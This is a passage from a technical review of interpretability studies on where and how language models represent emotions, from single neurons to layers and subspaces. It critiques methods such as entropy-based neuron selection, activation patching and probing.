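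Even with a threshold, the method may suit languages better than emotions. French and Chinese texts share few tokens, so a neuron can be active in one and inactive in the other. When Tang, Luo and colleagues masked the 5,153 neurons they had identified for Chinese, about 0.2% of the model's neurons, GPT-4's average rating of the model's Chinese answers fell from 4.30 to 2.46 out of 10. Masking random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. By contrast, an angry English dialogue and a sad one consist largely of the same words. A neuron that is active on half the tokens of one will usually be active on about half the tokens of the other, so few neurons can have both high activity and low entropy.

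Counting positive activations also ignores how strongly a neuron fires and what it adds to the residual stream. It misses the small outputs that neurons in Llama and most other recent models produce when their input is negative. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* describes an experiment in which zeroing only the negative inputs of a small set of neurons sharply reduced performance on grammar tests.

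### Masking until accuracy falls

In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used an entropy rule to select neurons in the same 8B Llama model, using a hand-labelled collection of everyday conversations. Zeroing these neurons raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, and replacing their activations with the average of the other neurons in the layer raised it for four. The team then designed a method called adaptive masking, which lowered accuracy for all six. The table shows the changes in accuracy.

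| Emotion | Zeroing | Average | Adaptive masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | +5.46 | +6.79 | −9.25 |
| Sadness | +4.32 | −1.13 | −8.63 |
| Anger | +7.92 | +5.84 | −10.14 |
| Fear | +1.22 | +5.37 | −7.85 |
| Surprise | −2.85 | −3.59 | −11.42 |
| Disgust | +3.47 | +5.62 | −14.26 |

Zheng and colleagues suspect that zeroing neurons triggers compensation and that weakening them avoids it. But adaptive masking also selects different neurons. It ranks them by how much their average activation $A$ differs between sentences with the target emotion and all other sentences:

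$$D_i=\frac{|A_{i,\text{target}}-A_{i,\text{non-target}}|}{A_{\text{all}}}$$

It then scales down the activations of the top 10% of neurons, ten times the share that the entropy rule selects. If accuracy on development data hasn't fallen, the procedure adjusts the selection threshold, strengthens the mask and tests again.

If you weaken a tenth of a network's neurons and keep weakening them until accuracy drops, a drop on the development data is almost guaranteed. The results in the table are more informative because they come from separate test data, which the team used only after the settings were final. On a second emotion dataset, accuracy also fell for every emotion, by between 6.37 and 12.39.

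So the damage carries over to new texts, but general damage to the model would too. A test of whether the neurons are specific to an emotion would need to put a random 10% of neurons through the same procedure, or at least report what each mask does to the other five emotions. The paper does neither. It also can't show that weakening works better than zeroing, because it changed the set of neurons and the type of mask together. Zeroing the larger set, or weakening the original one, would have separated the two effects.

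Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern for rhetorical devices. Zeroing the supposed humour neurons raised accuracy at detecting humour by 10.67, and the scores for metaphor and hyperbole also rose. This suggests a fault in the method rather than something peculiar to emotion.

The printed entropy formula may be part of the problem. It omits the step that makes the six shares add up to 1 and sums $-P\log P$ over the raw activation rates. A neuron that is active on every token or on none then scores 0, while one that is active on 90% of angry tokens and 5% of all others gets a much worse score. If the team's code follows the formula, many of their emotion neurons are almost always active or almost never active.

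That might also help explain why the two teams place emotion neurons at different depths of the same model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Lee and colleagues found few in the early layers, a sharp rise in the middle layers and then a decline, with a slight rise near the end. Zheng and colleagues found few in the first 25 of the 32 layers and a peak at the top. The teams used different texts, which could account for some of the disagreement, but at least one selection must poorly reflect where this model handles emotion.

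### Better-chosen neurons

The best evidence on the choice of neurons comes from models that process speech. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, compared several rules for selecting neurons in three such models. The models received recorded speech and had to pick the speaker's emotion from a numbered list, reordered for every clip. For each rule, the team zeroed the top 0.5% of neurons for one emotion at a time.

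Besides entropy, they tried two rules based on differences in how often a neuron is active. The first uses the gap between a neuron's activation rate for an emotion and its average rate across all the emotions. The second uses the gap between its highest and second-highest rates. Both correctly rank the neuron that is active on 60% of angry tokens, which scores 0.25 by the first rule and 0.30 by the second, above the near-silent neuron, which scores close to zero.

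The next table shows how many percentage points accuracy changed on the emotion that each mask targeted, averaged over three datasets.

| Model | Random | Lowest entropy | Gap from average | Gap from runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | +0.32 | +1.04 | −13.09 | −13.50 |
| Kimi-Audio | −0.51 | −0.81 | −13.63 | −11.65 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | −0.13 | −6.49 | −15.17 | −14.63 |

These are large losses, since the unmasked models labelled only 45% to 65% of the clips correctly. They are also fairly specific, since under the two gap rules, accuracy on the other emotions changed by less than 2 points on average. A rule that chose the most active neurons was much less specific. In Audio Flamingo 3, it lowered accuracy by about 35 points on the target emotion and equally on the others.

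In two of the three models, masking the lowest-entropy neurons had about as little effect as masking random ones. Zhao and colleagues don't describe an activity threshold, so this result is evidence against using entropy alone, not against the full method for finding language neurons. But Lee and Zheng describe using entropy alone.

The gap rules found neurons that the models use to label emotions, but half a percent of the neurons in a model this size is still a few thousand. Larger masks lowered accuracy more on the target emotion but also began to lower it on the others, and boosting the selected neurons raised accuracy on their emotion by only about 2 to 3 points. Like Lee's scores, these scores don't show whether the neurons help a model detect an emotion or produce its label. A mask that made a model less likely to answer "anger" would lower accuracy on angry clips and might raise it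 slightly on the rest, which is roughly what happened under the runner-up rule.

A selective neuron's role is even harder to determine without masking. *Lost in Activations* (Singh, De Clercq and Lefever, 2026) studied how XLM-R, a multilingual model fine-tuned to classify emotions in English, responded to texts in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. About 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons responded consistently in all four languages, about 35% did so in only one, and the rest responded only weakly. A few neurons varied strongly for sadness, while the variation for joy was spread over many.

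Singh and colleagues use "neuron" for each of the 768 coordinates of one layer's output. These are coordinates of the residual stream, not hidden units of an MLP block, so a peak in one of them is little evidence of which components produced it. The team did not mask any neurons and suggests ablation as future work. Judging by the audio results, some of these neurons may matter and others may not matter at all.

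### How models make up for missing parts

Language models do compensate for ablated components, and most of the evidence comes from attention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that when researchers ablate one attention layer, another can take over some of its work. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measured this effect for single attention heads in several model families.

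They began with a head's direct effect, the amount its output adds directly to the score of the correct next token. They replaced that output with the head's output on an unrelated text. If nothing else in the model responds, the score should fall by roughly the direct effect. Any shortfall is self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head adds 0.5 to a score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers showed this self-repair. It was usually partial, but it varied widely from token to token and sometimes more than made up for the loss.

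Some of the repair comes from normalization. Before computing the final scores, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling magnifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda attribute up to about 30% of self-repair to this effect. Zeroing a head distorts the size most, and they found that it could raise the correct token's score even when the head had been helping.

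That can't explain Zheng's result, though it looks similar, because the final rescaling multiplies the score of every possible answer by the same factor. The highest-scoring answer stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change.

Self-repair can also come from components that normally suppress a prediction. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes a head in the smallest GPT-2 that lowers a token's score if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. Without the earlier prediction, the head no longer lowers the score, which accounts for 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task. Rushing and Nanda found MLP neurons that behave similarly. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that this suppression is already present in the intact model, so what looks like a response to damage may only be the loss of that suppression.

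But some heads do compensate for the loss of others. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), researchers removed ten heads that retrieve information from Pythia-410M, one after another. Suppression nearly disappeared, and backup heads contributed more. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows that such backups are easy to miss. Eight known backup heads in the smallest GPT-2 looked unimportant when researchers ablated them in the intact model, but ranked near the top in importance after the main heads were removed.

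### Compensation or unused neurons?

These studies mostly concern attention heads in next-word prediction and simple retrieval tasks, so applying them to emotion neurons is reasonable but speculative. The size of the effect is also hard to explain by repair. If repair is usually partial, it should weaken the effect of masking, not reverse it. For zeroing to raise accuracy on five of six emotions, the repair would have to overcompensate almost every time.

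The audio results are also hard to reconcile with compensation as the main explanation. If models readily compensated for lost emotion neurons, they should have compensated for the ones the gap rules selected, yet masking those lowered scores by 11 to 15 points. It seems more likely that the models made little use of most low-entropy neurons. Low-entropy neurons might instead have backups that the others lack, but nobody has shown this.

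Redundancy is a third possibility, and researchers often fail to separate it from compensation. In the sentiment network, the other units already carried sentiment before anyone deleted the sentiment neuron, so they didn't have to change to make up for its loss. Emotion neurons could be redundant in the same way. Accuracy would not measure a partial loss that left the answer unchanged, but reporting the change in each label's score would reveal that loss.

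*Conditional Co-Ablation* offers a more direct test of compensation. Researchers could mask the anger neurons, then ablate other components and check whether any of these ablations have a larger effect than they do in the intact model. If compensation is protecting the model's accuracy, some of them should. None of these emotion studies included that test.

Unused neurons can't explain the disgust result in the 8B model. Masking about 1,600 neurons cut accuracy from 96% to 37%, so the mask almost certainly removed something the model was using. Disgust may depend more than other emotions on a few distinctive words, such as "gross" or "revolting". A neuron that responds to such words would be rarely active and very selective, so an entropy rule would tend to select it, and it would also be useful to the model. Lee's dialogues contained explicit expressions of emotion, so a test on scenes that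 convey disgust without naming it would help check this explanation. The 70B model may have more neurons that respond to the same words. That would fit Keeman's finding that the larger models were less affected by losing a whole attention or MLP block.

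## Is emotion worked out at one depth of the network?

Emotion processing could be confined to a few layers without being confined to a few neurons or heads. One layer of Llama-3.2-1B contains 8,192 neurons and 32 attention heads, so a process in only three layers could still involve thousands of components. Conversely, the circuits that Wang and colleagues found have few neurons per layer but span the whole network.

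The main evidence for localization by layer comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*. In that paper, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) argue that a few middle layers determine which emotion a model recognises.

### Three tests of the middle layers

The team tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The texts came from crowd-enVENT, a dataset in which people described events that made them feel a particular emotion, such as baking a strawberry cobbler (pride) or being attacked by a housemate with a knife (fear). There are 13 labels, including "neutral". Each prompt contained two labelled examples and then a new text, and the team took the label with the highest logit as the model's answer.

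The models agreed with the writers' own labels about 40% of the time or slightly more. Human readers agree with them about 50% of the time, and guessing would give about 7%. The team analysed only the texts that a model labelled correctly, which left at least 2,700. This makes sense if the aim is to explain how models reach the right answer, but it probably favours texts with clear cues, and models may process ambiguous texts differently.

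In Llama-3.2-1B, the accuracy of linear probes trained on the last token's activations at each layer rose until layer 10 of 16 and then barely changed. The other models also levelled off around the middle. A probe with one hidden layer also peaked around layer 10 in Llama-3.2-1B, but it did considerably better than the linear probe in the early layers. Some emotion information was evidently already there in a form that a linear probe can't detect, so the linear probe results don't show where that information first appears.

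Next, the team took pairs of texts with different emotions and patched the last token's activations from the first text's run into the second's. They counted a patch as successful if the answer changed to the first text's emotion. Patching the residual stream had no effect in the early layers but worked well from about layer 10 to the end. It was bound to work in the final layers, where the last token's residual stream determines the answer. Patching only the attention output is more informative, and it worked only around layers 9 to 11. Patching the MLP output worked in slightly later layers. Tak and colleagues suggest that attention heads in these layers gather emotional information from the text and bring it to the last token, where the MLP blocks process it.

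Finally, they replaced the outputs of attention and MLP blocks with zeros or random values. Replacing attention outputs in layer 10 alone clearly reduced accuracy. Replacing them in later layers made little difference, even when the team did so for a whole layer at every token. By that point, the last token seems to already contain the necessary information from the text. But the team changed only one layer or three adjacent layers at a time, so later layers might still compensate for one another.

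As a control, the team asked Llama-3.2-1B for the first word of each text instead of its emotion. The attention blocks that mattered most for this task were in the final layers, so the middle layers are not where the last token receives every kind of answer. However, finding the first word only requires copying, whereas identifying an emotion requires some understanding of the text. The middle layers might matter just as much for identifying a text's topic, and without a control like that, the experiment doesn't show that they specialise in emotion.

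### How narrow is the band?

The patching results are less precise than "layers 9 to 11" suggests, because Tak and colleagues patched five adjacent layers at once. They chose this window because smaller patches had less effect on larger models, and they wanted one size for every model. Five layers are 31% of Llama-3.2-1B but 12% of the 42-layer Gemma 2 9B.

The team plots each result at the middle layer of its window, so the successful windows in Llama-3.2-1B together cover layers 7 to 13. All of them include layers 9, 10 and 11, so those layers are the most likely candidates, but the result doesn't show that any one of them is enough by itself. With windows of one and three layers, patching still worked best at layer 10 but succeeded less often.

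Patching a wide window of layers can also make a process look more localized than it is. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) studied how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. Patching several adjacent MLP blocks together typically produced a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of their separate effects. The blocks may perform a computation together that none can perform alone, and patching them all may also stop the original information from re-entering between them. Zhang and Nanda advise treating the result as the joint effect of the window. On that reading, the emotion experiment shows that patching a band of middle layers can change the answer, but it doesn't show that layer 10 works out the emotion.

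Keeman removed single blocks from the same Llama model. On texts that Keeman classed as containing emotion words, removing an attention block reduced accuracy by more than 20% only at layer 9. This could be the layer that Tak and colleagues call layer 10, if Keeman counts layers from zero and they count from one.

However, when scenes implied an emotion without naming it, 12 of the 16 attention blocks and 14 of the 16 MLP blocks passed the same threshold. Keeman suggests that emotion words may give the model a shortcut through a narrow band of layers, while harder texts need most of the network. This is plausible, but a small model may also find these scenes so difficult that almost any damage leads to a wrong answer. Repeating the knockouts on an equally difficult task unrelated to emotion would help separate these explanations.

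Removing a single block affected Keeman's larger models much less than the smaller ones, which fits the finding that larger models need wider patches.

### Detecting emotion and naming it

Even if models identify a specific emotion in their middle layers, they may detect that a text is emotional much earlier. Keeman tested this by pairing each of the 96 scenes with a neutral version. In an example from *AIPsy-Affect* (2026), Keeman's larger follow-up set, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown by 4% and the brother is a co-signatory on the account.

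Probes separated emotional from neutral scenes almost perfectly in all six models. They reached their ceiling at layer 4 or 6 of 16 in the two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, layer 3 or 4 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, and layer 4 or 5 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. Probes that chose among eight emotions peaked later. Keeman concludes that models have two separable mechanisms, one for detecting emotional content and another for categorising it.

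The emotional scenes may be more vivid, so the probe could be detecting vividness rather than emotion. To check this, Keeman wrote 24 detailed but unemotional descriptions of subjects such as watchmaking and tidal flats. The probe gave them an average probability of 0.04 of being emotional and classified none as emotional, which is good evidence that it wasn't just detecting vivid writing. But nothing important happens to anyone in these descriptions, so the probe could still be detecting human stakes rather than emotion.

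The difference in depth is weaker evidence for two mechanisms. Separating emotional texts from neutral ones is easier than choosing between eight emotions, so a probe could reach its peak accuracy at an earlier layer even if a single process gradually sharpened the signal. A fairer test would compare two tasks of similar difficulty, such as separating emotional texts from neutral ones and separating grief from rage. If a probe could also separate grief from rage by layer 4, there would be little reason to think detection comes first.

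To get causal evidence, Keeman took three of the models and copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on the scenes without them. The patches succeeded in 87.5% of cases when the two texts had the same emotion and in every case when they had different emotions. Keeman infers that the patch carries a general signal that the text is emotional, which helps the model identify the scene's own emotion.

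But the paper defines a successful patch in two conflicting ways. In the discussion, a patch succeeds if the model then labels the scene correctly, but in a figure caption it succeeds if the answer shifts towards the emotion of the copied text. If the caption is right, copying from a rage text into a grief scene moved the answer towards rage, so the patch carried a specific emotion, which is the opposite of Keeman's conclusion.

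These results are inconclusive. The same-emotion test had only eight pairs, so 87.5% means that seven succeeded and one failed. The best patches were also at layers 9 to 11 of the small Llama model and layer 26 of the larger models, well after detection saturates. Patching in activations from neutral texts would be a useful control, because they shouldn't help if the benefit comes from a general emotional signal.

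*Negative Before Positive* (Venkatesh, 2026) reports a different split, with bad news having its peak effect at earlier layers than good news. The experiment used pairs of messages, such as a PhD rejection and a PhD acceptance, along with a neutral message about receiving an email. In three small models, patching bad news into the neutral run had its peak effect at 14–27% of the network's depth, compared with 53–66% for good news. Venkatesh suggests that words such as "rejected" may be distinctive enough for early layers to recognise.

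The early peak could also be an artefact. Venkatesh measured how strongly the model favoured positive words and defined the peak as the layer where patching changed this score the most. Bad news lowers the score, so taking the highest value without reversing the sign would have picked the layers where patching bad news had the least effect. The method section is unclear about whether the sign was reversed. Steering along the bad-news direction also had the opposite of the intended effect in the Llama model and only a weak effect in the two Qwen models, so the early peak needs independent confirmation.

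### Where emotion is worked out and where it is stored

The residual stream carries the output of earlier layers to later ones, so a probe could detect fear at layer 14 even if only layers 9 to 11 had computed it. A model can therefore process emotion at one stage and still contain emotion information in every later layer.

Patching can distinguish these two roles. Replacing the residual stream at layer 14 replaces the stored result, so the answer should change. Replacing only that layer's attention output should have little effect, because the layer adds little to the result. Tak and colleagues found this pattern.

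Their steering experiments support the same conclusion. According to appraisal theory in psychology, emotions arise from judgements about a situation, such as how pleasant it is and who is responsible for it. The team found directions for these judgements in Llama-3.2-1B. At layer 9, strengthening the judgement that someone else was responsible made the model answer "anger" more often, and weakening it made the model answer "guilt" more often. The same changes had much less effect in the later layers, but adding an emotion direction there still changed the answer. These results are consistent with the middle layers using the judgements to determine an emotion and the later layers mostly passing it on.

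Activations usually grow from layer to layer, so a steering push of fixed size becomes relatively weaker, which makes depths harder to compare. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) scaled the push to the size of the activations. In Qwen3-VL, a model that processes images and text, steering was about equally strong at 25%, 39% and 50% of the network's depth and weaker near the output. This is hard to explain if an emotion direction matters at only one layer.

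Probes also show how far through the network emotion information persists. In *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) trained probes to classify Reddit-style comments as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions. The table shows the probes' accuracy at five depths.

| Depth | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14% | 14% |
| 25% | 64% | 74% |
| 50% | 72% | 78% |
| 75% | 80% | 77% |
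| 100% | 79% | 77% |

Probe accuracy rises early and hardly falls before the output. These probes had a hidden layer, which may be partly why they did so well at 25% depth. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) found a similar plateau with linear probes, whose accuracy peaked at layer 11 but was about the same from layer 8 to layer 17. Its main probe picked the correct emotion out of ten 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier based only on word frequencies. Much of the accuracy of such probes may therefore come from vocabulary. Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, also report that the geometry of emotion is stable across depth.

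The stored information also affects the model's answers. In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) identified emotion features in the residual streams of seven models using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into a small number of more interpretable features. They then deleted the emotion features one layer at a time. In Gemma-2-9B, deleting those in the earliest layers changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while deleting those in the final layers changed up to about 80%.

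This is compatible with the finding that later attention blocks are dispensable, because the two experiments remove different things. Knocking out a late attention block leaves the stored emotion in place, whereas deleting the features removes it. Later layers can gather the information again from the text after an early deletion, but few layers remain to do so after a late one. Shu and colleagues also deleted the features in one layer and restored those in the next layer that had any. This recovered 73–105% of the lost signal for fear and 51–75% for disgust, so successive layers seem to pass on much of the same information.

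It's still unclear whether the middle layers compute the emotion or copy it from earlier tokens. Earlier layers might identify fear at the end of the sentence about the knife, and attention heads in layers 9 to 11 might then copy the result to the last token, which would produce much the same patching results. Tak and colleagues compared the last five tokens of the prompt and found a clear peak only at the final one, but the model could have identified the emotion earlier in the text. Patching those earlier tokens one layer at a time would show whether they already carry a specific emotion before the middle layers.

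## How widely is emotion information spread across neurons and layers?

Even if a model computes an emotion in a few middle layers, information about that emotion may be present almost everywhere in the network. Reichman and colleagues examined five open models, chiefly the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and concluded that emotional information is "distributed broadly and redundantly throughout the network". They compare this to the view in neuroscience that emotions arise from general-purpose processes across the brain rather than from dedicated regions.

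Reichman's team found that, on average, 75% of the neurons in a layer passed a demanding test for detecting one of six basic emotions. Lee and colleagues counted only 1% of neurons as emotion neurons, but the two figures don't conflict. Lee's team decided in advance to take the most selective 1%, whereas Reichman's team counted every neuron that passed a set threshold.

### Scoring each neuron as a detector

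The test, ML-AURA, comes from earlier work on reducing toxic text. It treats each neuron as a detector for one label, such as anger. It records the neuron's highest activation across the tokens of each text, then checks whether these peaks are higher for angry texts than for the others.

The threshold was an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen angry text scores higher than a randomly chosen text of another kind. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a neuron peaks at 5 and 3 on two angry texts and at 4, 2 and 1 on three others. The angry text has the higher peak in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

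In Llama 3.1 8B, 98% of neurons passed for sadness, 97% for surprise and 48% for fear. The average for the labels envy, excitement and neutral was 88%. The share of neurons that passed was 79% in MLP layers and 76.5% in attention layers. It showed no steady trend with depth. It was 76% in the first layer, peaked at 79% in layer 26 and was 76.3% in the last layer. In the other four models, more than half of the neurons passed at every layer.

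Attention layers have no neurons in the sense used so far, so some of these units must be coordinates of the vectors that attention blocks compute. The paper also describes ML-AURA as using a different measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, but then reports its results in AUROC. The choice matters because, when a label is rare, AUROC can be high even if most of the texts a neuron flags don't have that label. For example, suppose a neuron has an AUROC of 0.9 on 100 angry texts and 800 others, and its peak activations for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. A cutoff midway between the curves would catch about 82 of the angry texts but also about 146 of the others.

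### Too many emotions per neuron

The percentages have a more basic problem. If 75% of neurons pass for each of six emotions and 88% pass for each of the other three labels, the average neuron passes for about seven of the nine labels. That is impossible if the labels are equally common and each one is compared, as the paper describes, with the other eight.

A single neuron can exceed an AUROC of 0.9 for at most two of the nine labels. If the labels are ranked by how strongly the neuron responds to them, the first can rank above all eight others, for an AUROC of 1. The second can rank above at most seven (0.875) and the third above at most six (0.75). If the first two are tied, both can reach 0.94, but the top three can never average more than 0.875, so they can't all exceed 0.9. The share of neurons that exceed 0.9, averaged across the labels, can therefore be at most two in nine, or 22%.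 Also counting neurons that respond unusually weakly to an emotion would only raise the limit to 44%.

The reported figures are possible if most of the comparison text was neutral and quiet neurons also counted. A neuron that only distinguishes emotional language from plain language would then qualify for nearly every label. The figures would still be evidence that information about emotional language is widespread, but not that most neurons distinguish sadness from fear. They could also result from an error in scoring or reporting.

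The paper doesn't name the dataset behind these percentages. The label "envy" suggests it was the team's synthetic data, in which a model had rewritten neutral sentences to express a chosen emotion, but the paper introduces its main evaluation with eight human-written datasets. Synthetic rewrites would make the task easier, because a model prompted to make a sentence sad will usually make it unmistakably sad and may use the same few devices each time.

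Scoring each text by its highest activation adds to this problem, because one distinctive token can set the score. Longer texts also have more chances to produce a high peak. If activations were random, a text twice as long as another would have the higher peak two-thirds of the time, giving an AUROC of 0.67 with no emotion involved. Length alone would produce an AUROC of 0.9 only if one text were nine times as long as the other, but a smaller difference in length could push a modest real difference over the threshold.

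Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, shows that peak scores can mislead. Hollowell took 171 emotion directions from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B and looked for the tokens with the highest projection scores in 47,274 documents. For 53% of the directions, the top token was a numeral, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word. Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often. Among the top documents that contained the name of the emotion, the peak fell on that word only 6% of the time. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the directions did track emotion, but the highest-scoring token was a poor guide to where the emotion appeared in the text. ML-AURA relies on the same kind of maximum, although it uses neurons rather than directions.

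Even a sound selectivity score would not show that a model uses a neuron to process emotion. A strong sadness signal in the residual stream could shift the activity of thousands of neurons, including one whose only effect is to make commas more likely. "Redundantly" is a stronger claim than "broadly" because it implies the model could lose many of these neurons and still handle emotion. Testing that would have required removing neurons, which the team did not do.

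### A subspace for emotion

Reichman's team also looked at the combined activity of all the units in a layer. Reichman and colleagues ran the rewritten sentences through the model and averaged the activations over each text's tokens, which gave one vector per text at each layer. They subtracted the overall mean, stacked the vectors as the rows of a matrix $X$, and applied singular value decomposition (SVD):

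$$X=U\Sigma V^{\top}$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in activation space. The texts differ most along the first direction, then along the second once the first is set aside, and so on. The entries of $\Sigma$ measure the variation along each direction. The first 50 directions span a subspace with about 1% of the 4,096 dimensions in Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream.

SVD doesn't use the emotion labels. The team assumed that the leading directions would reflect emotion because emotion is the main systematic variation in the data. But the sentences also differ in topic, and subtracting one overall mean doesn't remove those differences, unlike the event-by-event subtraction that Wang and colleagues used. The assumption needs support from how the emotions are arranged along those directions.

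The emotions kept a similar order along each direction from layer to layer. The average Spearman correlation between the rankings at different layers, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.87 for the first direction, 0.83 for the second and 0.80 for the third. Moving one of the nine emotions three places gives a correlation of 0.90, so the typical change between layers was slightly larger than that. The order was less stable in the base version of OLMo 2, another open model, with correlations of 0.76, 0.70 and 0.69.

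The first direction runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, a dimension psychologists call valence. The team interprets the next three as dominance, approach versus avoidance, and arousal (how activated or calm an emotion is). These interpretations are more speculative, since there are usually several ways to interpret nine points on a line. On the approach-avoidance direction, anger falls with fear on the avoidance side, whereas many psychologists treat anger as an approach emotion.

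A stable order across layers shows that later layers preserve the arrangement of emotions. It doesn't show that each layer contributes to that arrangement, and neither does the success of probes at many depths.

### From synthetic to human-written text

The team then tested linear probes on the eight human-written datasets, which include tweets, news headlines and plays in English, Spanish, French, German, Italian and Hindi. Average accuracy was 42% to 46%, depending on the model. Within the 50-dimensional subspace, it was 34% to 39%, so this small subspace keeps most of the probes' accuracy. These scores are hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly every neuron detects sadness very well, though accuracy over many labels and AUROC for one label aren't directly comparable. The human-written texts were also probably much harder to classify than whatever data ML-AURA used.

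The averages include unusual results on EmoEvent, a collection of English and Spanish tweets. Probes scored 11% in four of the five models, the same as guessing among nine labels. In the base Llama model, they scored 55% on the English tweets and 50% on the Spanish ones. The low scores seem more likely to come from a fault in the probing than from four models having no information about emotion in tweets. Without EmoEvent, the average for the instruction-tuned Llama model rises from 43% to 52%.

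The team also measured how well mapping texts into the synthetic emotion space preserves the distances between them. One measure, stress, is 0 if all distances are preserved. For comparison, they ran school maths problems through the instruction-tuned Llama model, expecting a poor fit, and got a stress of 0.52. But German plays scored 0.51 and news headlines 0.60, so by this measure some emotional texts fitted about as poorly as maths or worse. Other measures of distortion did distinguish the maths problems, although several emotion datasets were also highly distorted in many layers. The evidence that emotions share a rough arrangement is stronger than the evidence that they share a detailed one.

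### Control through a few dimensions

To test whether the subspace affects behaviour, the team trained a small network for each emotion. Each network takes a text's position in the first 40 dimensions at selected layers as input and shifts the activations to make the model output the target emotion. The rate at which Llama 3.1 8B gave the target as its top answer rose from 9% to 83% on English texts and from 8% to 84% on texts in other languages.

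The subspace therefore gives good control over the model's answer. This is weak evidence of how many neurons the model normally relies on, because the network could learn any shift that produced the right word. In a follow-up on three cases, chosen to range from easy to hard, two dimensions reached nearly 100% in all three, while 25 dimensions reached only 6% for fear in Hindi stories. A few dimensions can evidently control the answer even if the information is widespread, though the erratic results also suggest unstable training.

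### The same geometry in other open models

Several 2026 studies, most prompted by Anthropic's work on emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested whether this arrangement recurs. Hollowell closely followed Anthropic's published procedure. Claude wrote 1,200 stories for each of 171 emotions without naming the emotion. Hollowell then averaged Gemma's activations for each emotion, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed directions that also varied in neutral dialogues.

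At layer 31 of 46, the main axis of variation had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings of valence, and the second had a correlation of 0.67 with arousal. The valence result also held in other layers and with smaller sets of emotions. Arousal appeared clearly only in the later layers and with the full set of emotions, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

Hollowell repeated the analysis on the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors it looks up before any layer runs. The table compares the two analyses.

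| Measure | Embeddings | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Similarity of "afraid" and "scared" directions | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Similarity of whole arrangement to layer 31 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Much of the geometry is thus present in the choice of words, even in stories that never name the emotion. This could explain why researchers find emotion information at every depth, and why Reichman's team found as many selective neurons in the first layer as in the last. A valence axis in an early layer may reflect little more than the text's vocabulary. Arousal is better evidence that the layers add something, since the embeddings contain little information about it.

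van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found a less uniform picture in two smaller models. Their highest correlations with valence were 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. In Apertus, the correlation was near zero through the first half of the network and then rose sharply. In Gemma, it was high early on and collapsed around layer 18 of 42, although the overall arrangement of emotions hardly changed there. The collapse may only mean that some other difference between the emotions became the main axis, since the team tracked valence through that axis alone.

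The direction that best matched valence also changed considerably from layer to layer. So the order of emotions can stay similar while the direction that encodes it rotates, and a direction taken from one layer may not work at another. Some of this change could be noise, because the team used only nine stories per emotion from each source. Correlations with arousal also depended on which model wrote the stories, reaching 0.45 for Gemma's but no more than 0.21 for Apertus's.

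*Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) had the broadest sample, comparing 21 emotion vectors across twelve models from six families using the same procedure. According to Hollowell, it also showed that differences in implementation can nearly eliminate agreement between studies. Disagreements about the exact layer or strength of an emotion direction may therefore come from differences in method as much as from differences between models.

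### Is the emotion space flat?

All these methods look for linear directions. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether that is adequate, using activations from Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on human-written Reddit comments. For each pair of emotions, they trained a classifier on the activations and used its accuracy as the distance between the two, so emotions that are hard to tell apart are close together.

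The emotions formed a rough V when mapped onto two dimensions, with neutral at the point and positive and negative emotions along the arms. Human ratings form a similar shape because strongly pleasant and unpleasant emotions both tend to be more arousing than neutral states. The map matched human ratings better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

A V is bent, so a single straight valence axis can't represent it well. Choi and Weber compared a standard linear method with one that measures distance along the bend. The second method preserved each emotion's neighbours noticeably better in one dimension, but hardly better in two or more. They conclude that the space is almost flat. Two or more straight directions are therefore a reasonable approximation. A replication on Llama 3 70B found the same V.

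Choi and Weber also found that the variation was spread over many dimensions, which seems to conflict with Reichman's small subspace. They measured this with the participation ratio, an estimate of how many dimensions matter:

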